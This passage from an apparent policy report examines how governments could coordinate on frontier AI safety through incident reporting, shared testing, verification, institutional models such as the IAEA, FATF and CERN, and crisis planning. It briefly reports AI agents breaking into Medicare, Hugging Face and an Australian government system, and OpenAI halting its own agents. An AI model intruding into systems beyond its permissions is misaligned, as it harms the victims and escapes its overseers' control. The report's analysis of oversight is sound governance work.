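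In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argued that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against loss of control, but that it needs the United States and China on board. The G20's main attraction is that both are members. Only six of its 19 member countries are confirmed to have signed either Call, or eight if the Dutch list is right about Britain and Japan. G20 leaders normally decide by consensus, but they adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 despite an American boycott. A compact without the United States is therefore possible, but it would not bind the government with authority over most frontier developers.

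Burnham could try to win Trump's signature with softer wording, like that of the New Delhi declaration, but the resulting compact would change little despite having the right signatories. Alternatively, the willing countries could agree on a common form for reporting incidents, a contact point in each capital and a shared way to test models, while leaving room for the United States and China to join. They could do this without American or Chinese consent, but they would still need American companies to send the reports and supply the models.

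## What coordination would require, and which institutions are missing

In each of the seven cases, someone had important information early, but governments that needed it got it late, incompletely, or not at all.

| Case | Who knew first | How others learned | What was lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic, then its partners and the US government | Through British tests of most versions; no foreign government could test Mythos 5.1 at launch | Access that another government cannot switch off |
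| Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins | OpenAI in the first, the victim in the second | Through an email to a public mailbox; through the victim's own disclosure | A duty to warn foreign governments |
| Network of institutes | Whichever institute tested the model | Through joint exercises and published methods | A procedure for sharing confidential results |
| Scientific panels | Companies and independent researchers | Through published reports | A way to use unpublished evidence |
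| EU AI Act | The developers | Through answers to the Commission's questions | Staff to check the answers, and a route to other governments |
| US-China talks | Each country's own companies | Through public statements, intelligence and tests of open-weight models | A means of checking promises |
| The two Calls | Developers and the few states with testers | Through promised publications that have no date | Deadlines, thresholds and an institution |

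### Six functions

The last column points to six functions. Governments would have to test models together, warn each other of incidents, agree on which capability levels call for action, check that the others keep their promises, respond jointly in a crisis, and help states without their own experts. Existing institutions already do part of the work for nearly all of these functions.

The Network comes closest to shared testing, with common guidance and three joint exercises, but its members have no right to test the same unreleased model. Britain has the testers but no legal power to demand a model. The European Commission has that power but few testers. Because it may appoint independent experts to test a model, it could in principle appoint British testers, if EU secrecy rules and the US government allowed it.

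To report an AI incident to another government, a government needs an agreed format, a deadline and a designated recipient. The OECD has outlined a format by proposing common fields for incident reports, and the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends these fields as a basis for connecting national systems. No international agreement sets a deadline or designates a recipient.

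Developers set thresholds in their own safety policies and the EU has one for training computation, but nobody has the authority to declare that a model has crossed a threshold that several states recognise. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) describes a precedent from banking. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, regulators began to score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. A bank whose score passes a set level automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital. Regulators can apply this rule without agreeing on how likely a bank is to fail, but they need every bank to report the same figures in the same way, which AI developers do not do.

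Verification between rival states is the least developed function. Satellites and intelligence agencies provide some of it, and the European Commission can check developers that sell in Europe. The rest depends on unfinished devices and an inspectorate that no one has proposed in detail.

Nobody has a mandate to lead a joint response to an AI crisis. National computer emergency teams already help each other with ordinary cyberattacks, and the United States and China have agreed on a channel for incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI stopped its own agents, but governments would have had to improvise if it had been unable to, or if the agents had been running on rented computers in several countries. Public health agencies rehearse for this kind of problem. In April 2026 the World Health Organization ran a multinational exercise to test how information and staff would move between countries in an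 outbreak, and the World Internet Conference offers this as an example for AI.

States without expertise can read the UN panel's reports and use Britain's free testing software, and some can join the new World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. Its stated purposes include safe and fair development of AI, but it is too new to tell whether it will train testers or mainly spread Chinese technology. Most of all, these states lack a team that will examine a particular model or break-in at their request.

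### What the readiness assessment adds

A study by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, offers a partial check on this list. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the study, which rates 24 countries on 22 indicators. The researchers looked for public laws, documents and records of action up to 31 August 2026 and placed each country in one of five tiers. They count the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

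| Function | Closest indicator | Countries with stable arrangements, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing | Adversarial testing and system-level evaluation | Fewer than 10 |
| Notice of incidents | Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Common thresholds | None | – |
| Verification | Independent verification and compliance review | 10 |
| Joint response | Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 |
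| Help for others | Training, tools and shared knowledge | 9 |

The study gives some of these results only as percentages, so the counts are calculated from its totals. Sixteen countries have stable arrangements for setting standards, and 14 have them for taking part in international bodies, twice as many as have a working way to exchange warnings. This supports the view that incident notification is among the largest gaps.

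The assessment is weaker evidence about verification than the figure of 10 suggests, because the indicator covers matters such as domestic certification schemes. A country could score well and have no means of checking a rival. The same problem explains the empty row. A common threshold can exist only between countries, so a study that examines them one at a time cannot find it.

The method has other limitations too. A rating of "no" means researchers found no public evidence, so a secret arrangement between intelligence agencies would not count. Because they credited EU law to France, Germany and Italy separately, one regulation may account for several of the better ratings. Only three of the 24 countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are in the lower income groups, so the sample provides little information about the states that most need help. The contributors include staff of Chinese technology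 companies, although the study avoids overall scores and rankings, which would have been easiest to bias.

### Four models from 2023

Most current proposals for institutions resemble one that Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, set out before the first AI safety summit. The eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, academics and Yoshua Bengio. They listed what international bodies might need to do about AI and grouped the tasks into four models:

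- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts to a common view of opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate change.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would acquire or build advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it.
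- An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers in one well-equipped laboratory.

The two bodies that Bengio leads or co-chairs now resemble the Commission. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build consensus effectively, and suggested that lighter advisory panels might keep up better. The UN panel produced its first brief quickly, which supports their view so far.

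The Collaborative's technology unavoidably becomes more dangerous to share as it becomes more useful, because a model that can find the flaws in a hospital's network can also find them for an attacker. Ho and colleagues suggested excluding states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or requiring members to accept safety rules. The second idea would give poorer states a reason to accept monitoring, but it offers nothing to the United States or China, which already have the technology.

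The Governance Organization would be the hardest to create. The least intrusive version would have states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A more intrusive version would review whether each state has good rules and enforces them. The most intrusive would send inspectors to data centres. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder with each step.

### What the precedents can inspect and punish

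Three organisations are the usual models for such a body, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, is the model for a joint research project.

| Body | How it began | What it can inspect | What it can do to offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A treaty in force since 1957, following a proposal by President Eisenhower in 1953 | Nuclear material and sites that states declare, and more in states that accept an extra protocol | Report them to the UN Security Council |
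| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A convention that 52 states signed in 1944 | National aviation authorities | Publish the findings; other states may then refuse flights |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | A decision of the G7 summit in 1989, without a treaty | Countries' laws against money laundering and how well they enforce them | Put them on a public list that makes banks wary |
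| CERN | A convention among 12 European states, in force since 1954 | Nothing | End membership or cooperation |

The IAEA got its powers slowly. Most countries accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look beyond declared sites, dates from 1997 and followed the discovery that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. An AI agency founded next year would probably not begin with the powers the IAEA has now.

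Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy. Chips are a closer equivalent to uranium, though counting them does not show what they are being used for. A larger problem is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts its five recognised nuclear powers from compulsory inspection, and they open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI treaty on the same pattern would subject nearly every country except the United States and China to inspection. It would also be hardest to enforce against those two, because both can veto action in the Security Council. Even a state without a veto may defy enforcement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, after the IAEA had found it in breach, and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

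The International Civil Aviation Organization audits governments and leaves the oversight of airlines to national authorities. It has little power to punish anyone itself, but the European Union and the United States restrict airlines from countries with poor oversight. Ho and colleagues imagined something similar for AI, in which states would refuse imports from countries that a new international organisation had not certified.

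A country can keep out an airliner by refusing to let it land, however, while banning a model's sale does not prevent attacks by agents running on that model elsewhere. Aviation authorities also agree on how to test a wing, but evaluators do not yet agree on how to test a model's alignment. ICAO audits require each state to have a regulator, and few states have one for frontier AI. The United States has no federal one. An ICAO-style audit could start with simpler questions, such as whether a country has an office that answers incident warnings at night.

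The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the most encouraging precedent for coordinating quickly. It began with 16 members and no treaty, and more than 200 jurisdictions now say they will follow its standards. The United States was a founder and China joined in 2007, so both have accepted reviews by foreign officials in at least one sensitive field. Ho and colleagues note that many non-member states adopt the standards because they see doing so as in their own interest. Part of that interest is staying off the FATF's list of countries with weak controls, since banks charge more for dealing with a listed country or avoid it altogether.

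That pressure works best on countries that need the world's banks more than the banks need them, but the likely targets of an AI list would include the two largest economies. Cloud companies and chip makers could in theory treat a listed developer as banks treat a listed country, but many of the important ones are American, and the US government could forbid it. A FATF review also takes more than a year, and developers may release several generations of models in that time.

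CERN exists because no European country could afford the equipment alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, which physicists can accept because a new particle gives no state an advantage. Some AI safety research would fit those rules, but some also improves a model's capabilities. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, while Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend more than 500 billion dollars on equipment and buildings in 2026. On a budget like CERN's, a joint laboratory could not build frontier models and would have to borrow them.

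Developers might refuse to give researchers full access to their models, because the researchers could copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues did not resolve this problem, but pointed out that some research does not need full access to the newest models. Researchers can develop evaluations with customer-level access, and those who study a model's internal workings need its parameters but can often use an older model. Ho and colleagues also did not settle whether the laboratory would draw safety specialists away from the companies whose systems need them, but suggested joint appointments to prevent this.

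Such a laboratory would be particularly well suited to developing a device for monitoring data centres. American and Chinese engineers who want to do this monitoring need a device that both governments have examined. They don't need a frontier model to build it, and working on it together would help make it trustworthy.

### A UN agency or a smaller club

The case for putting a new institution inside the United Nations is that every state would have a say. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025) argues that rules made by one country or region cannot easily constrain AI, while no country can escape its effects. It concludes that the governance system should centre on the UN and give all states a fair part in it. It also criticises export controls as a zero-sum policy that leaves less room for cooperation.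 Both positions match the Chinese government's, but the argument for the UN does not depend on China's view, since Kenya and Brazil would have the same reason to prefer the UN to a club of rich countries.

A UN agency could perform some of the six functions well. It could keep the list of contact points, run exercises, and send experts to states that have none. These tasks need broad membership and little power. It would be much worse at verification, or at obtaining an unreleased model, because the United States opposes such a body and could keep its companies out. Negotiations among 193 states would also be slow. Ho and colleagues suggested that smaller groups might deal with urgent risks first, though they warned that other states may be reluctant to join later under rules they had no part in writing.

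In a Project Syndicate commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose a club of middle powers. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. They would pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and jointly monitor incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to arrive at the Geneva summit in June 2027 with an agreed agenda and clear red lines.

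A made-up example shows why members have to combine their markets. Suppose a developer earns 60 billion dollars a year, 15 billion of it from the club, and the tests and delay would cost it 3 billion. The developer would lose less by taking the tests than by leaving if the whole club insists on them, but not if the only member insisting is one where it earns 1 billion. Each member therefore depends on the others to keep insisting, yet each would be tempted to let the newest model in early and leave enforcement to the rest.

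It is doubtful that these countries would hold firm. Wilkinson and colleagues find that middle powers worry so much about access to frontier technology that they no longer want strict rules. Japan's prime minister said after the Paris meeting that states could oversee models in different ways. The EU already applies a condition close to the proposed one, though it does not require approval before release, and the American government has accused it of unfair treatment. A club would face the same accusation and possibly tariffs.

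Even if the club held together, it would have two limits. A company that keeps a model for its own use does not need foreign markets for it, and the June export order showed that Washington can stop an American company from supplying any foreigner. The club has the most influence over a developer that wants to sell a model and has its own government's permission to submit it for testing, which is still the case for most releases.

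### Starting inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes starting with outside evaluators who work inside the companies, where the information is. Regulation and coordination of the pace of AI development across the industry would come next, followed by global cooperation.

Companies can admit evaluators without waiting for a law, and evaluators who are present during training can see a model months before any government tests a finished version. Their findings could also help lawmakers write rules that fit how developers work. But other governments benefit only if evaluators are allowed to share findings with them, which normally depends on the evaluators' contract with the company. Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the terms OpenAI agreed with its assessors in November already fell short of what Sam Altman had promised.

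Evaluation of AI companies, the first step, may need support from the later ones, domestic regulation and a global agreement. A company that slows down because its evaluators are worried loses ground to competitors that don't. Domestic regulation would protect it from American rivals, but only an agreement with China would protect it from Chinese ones. If a global agreement takes ten years, companies will be under pressure for all that time to keep evaluations from slowing them down.

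In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposed a more permanent role for private bodies. Governments would license them to set safety standards and certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. Private verifiers can pay the salaries specialists command and revise standards faster than a parliament can. They can also work across borders more easily than officials, since several governments can recognise the same certificate.

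Shipping has worked in much this way since the nineteenth century. Private classification societies inspect ships for the owners, and many governments accept their certificates. The weakness is that the owner chooses and pays the inspector, who is therefore tempted to be lenient. In 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany and polluted the French coast a few weeks after passing an inspection, and French courts later held the society that had certified it partly responsible. Inspectors have less reason to be lenient if the government can withdraw their licence, provided officials know enough to notice leniency. Ball's plan therefore still needs competent governments, even though it gives them less to do.

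Even a strict verifier could confirm only that a developer ran the tests it claims to have run and followed its own policy, not that the model will behave safely in untested situations.

### The case against relying on governments

Some critics think that we shouldn't look to governments for AI safety at all. *Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks, a specialist on technology in the United States and China, as saying that cyber vulnerabilities "don't map neatly onto state borders". Each government protects its own territory, but people in many countries use the same software.

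The events of 2026 provide a good deal of evidence for this view. The US government withheld a model from a close ally's most capable testing institute. CAISI stopped publishing its results. Australian officials left a warning unread for a day and a half, then rated it minor. Intelligence agencies also have a standing reason to keep software flaws secret so that they can use them.

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and British hospitals cancelled operations. The attackers used a tool that the NSA is widely believed to have developed and then lost. Wilkinson and colleagues recount that private firms led the first response in Britain, with informal help from the new National Cyber Security Centre, and that an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name.

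The same case shows the limits of private expertise. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it, and making them do so required someone with authority over them. Companies were hardly more reliable than governments in 2026, given that OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agent had been inside an Australian government system. Companies also cannot compel a competitor to accept a test or make promises to Beijing on behalf of the United States. The critics are right that a plan should not depend on one government being honest and alert, which is a reason to have several testers, direct links between technical experts, and notices that go to the victim as well as to the state. Companies would be unlikely to provide all of these unless governments required it.

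### Whether agreement will take a crisis

All these routes require governments to act before a disaster, and Wilkinson and colleagues think they probably won't. In their account, the United States and China each put national advantage first, international institutions cannot enforce anything, companies spend far more than their regulators do, and governments no longer agree on basic facts. Better-designed summits do not change this. A crisis might, because it makes inaction more damaging, concentrates authority among a few people, and weakens those who would otherwise block a decision.

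Wilkinson and colleagues compare three crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, economists broadly understood how it spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks. WannaCry led Britain to reorganise its defences but produced few international arrangements, since no institution was responsible for such an attack. COVID-19 killed far more people than either, with estimates of excess deaths between 19 and 36 million. Yet governments argued over its origin, competed for vaccines and afterwards agreed on a treaty whose key commitments Wilkinson and colleagues consider non-binding or missing.

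They conclude from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its cause is undeniable, it harms all major powers alike, experts already have authority, and institutions are in place to act. Countries with little say in the negotiations that follow have the results imposed on them, as many poorer countries did after the 2008 crisis.

Their proposals aim to put those conditions in place beforehand:

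- Diplomats would draft treaties in separate modules, to be completed when the nature of the crisis is known. An amendment to the ozone treaty existed in draft for years before states adopted it in Kigali in 2016.
- States would agree on red lines whose crossing sets off a prepared response.
- AI safety institutes would get a formal role in crises, money for it, and teams that can work across borders, beginning with allied countries.
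- National laws would let officials demand data or suspend an AI system for a limited time, under the supervision of courts.
- Developers would build in circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce something dangerous, and ways to shut a whole system down.
- Governments would set up private channels, investigate causes jointly and rehearse with one another.

Much of this is sensible whether or not one accepts the theory. Building on the institutes looks like a weaker choice than it did in March 2026, because the American institute now answers increasingly to the White House and has stayed out of joint tests. The shutdown mechanisms, like those in the Paris Call, would not cover copies of open-weight models.

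Waiting for a crisis to force agreement is dangerous. A financial crisis leaves governments in charge and able to learn from it, but a severe loss of control over AI might not. Suppose that each year brings a 10 per cent chance of a crisis that shocks governments into agreement and a 2 per cent chance of one from which they cannot recover. If nothing else changes, there is a one in six chance that the unrecoverable crisis comes first. These figures are invented, but any figures in that range would make waiting a poor plan. Waiting is even worse because the crisis that brings agreement must be undeniable and harm every major power equally, so it would have to be very large.

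A crisis may also push states away from coordination. After a large attack by AI agents, a government might decide it needs stronger models for its defence and so give its developers more freedom. Scott Bessent already argues that the American lead is the best protection against Chinese models.

Wilkinson and colleagues would prefer governments to agree before a disaster, and they call their own approach "explicitly second-best". The objection therefore applies less to their paper than to anyone who uses its argument as an excuse to wait. Governments still have to set priorities, because the officials who draft a treaty for after the disaster are often the same people who could be negotiating one to prevent it.

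The theory had a small test in the summer of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that came to light after it got more attention than any earlier failure of AI control. They were followed by a voluntary accord in Washington, a US-China channel without agreed rules, two non-binding Calls and a plan for mandatory reporting in Australia. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that their conditions were not met, because the harm was limited and fell mostly on American and Australian systems. That is fair, but it also shows that the theory is hard to refute, because when a crisis changes little, one can nearly always find a condition that was missing.

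Within two months of a clear breach, Australia's government moved from studying mandatory reporting to announcing it. Other governments could adopt the same rule without first suffering a breach of their own. A short agreement to share such reports would require neither inspectors nor the consent of every major power.
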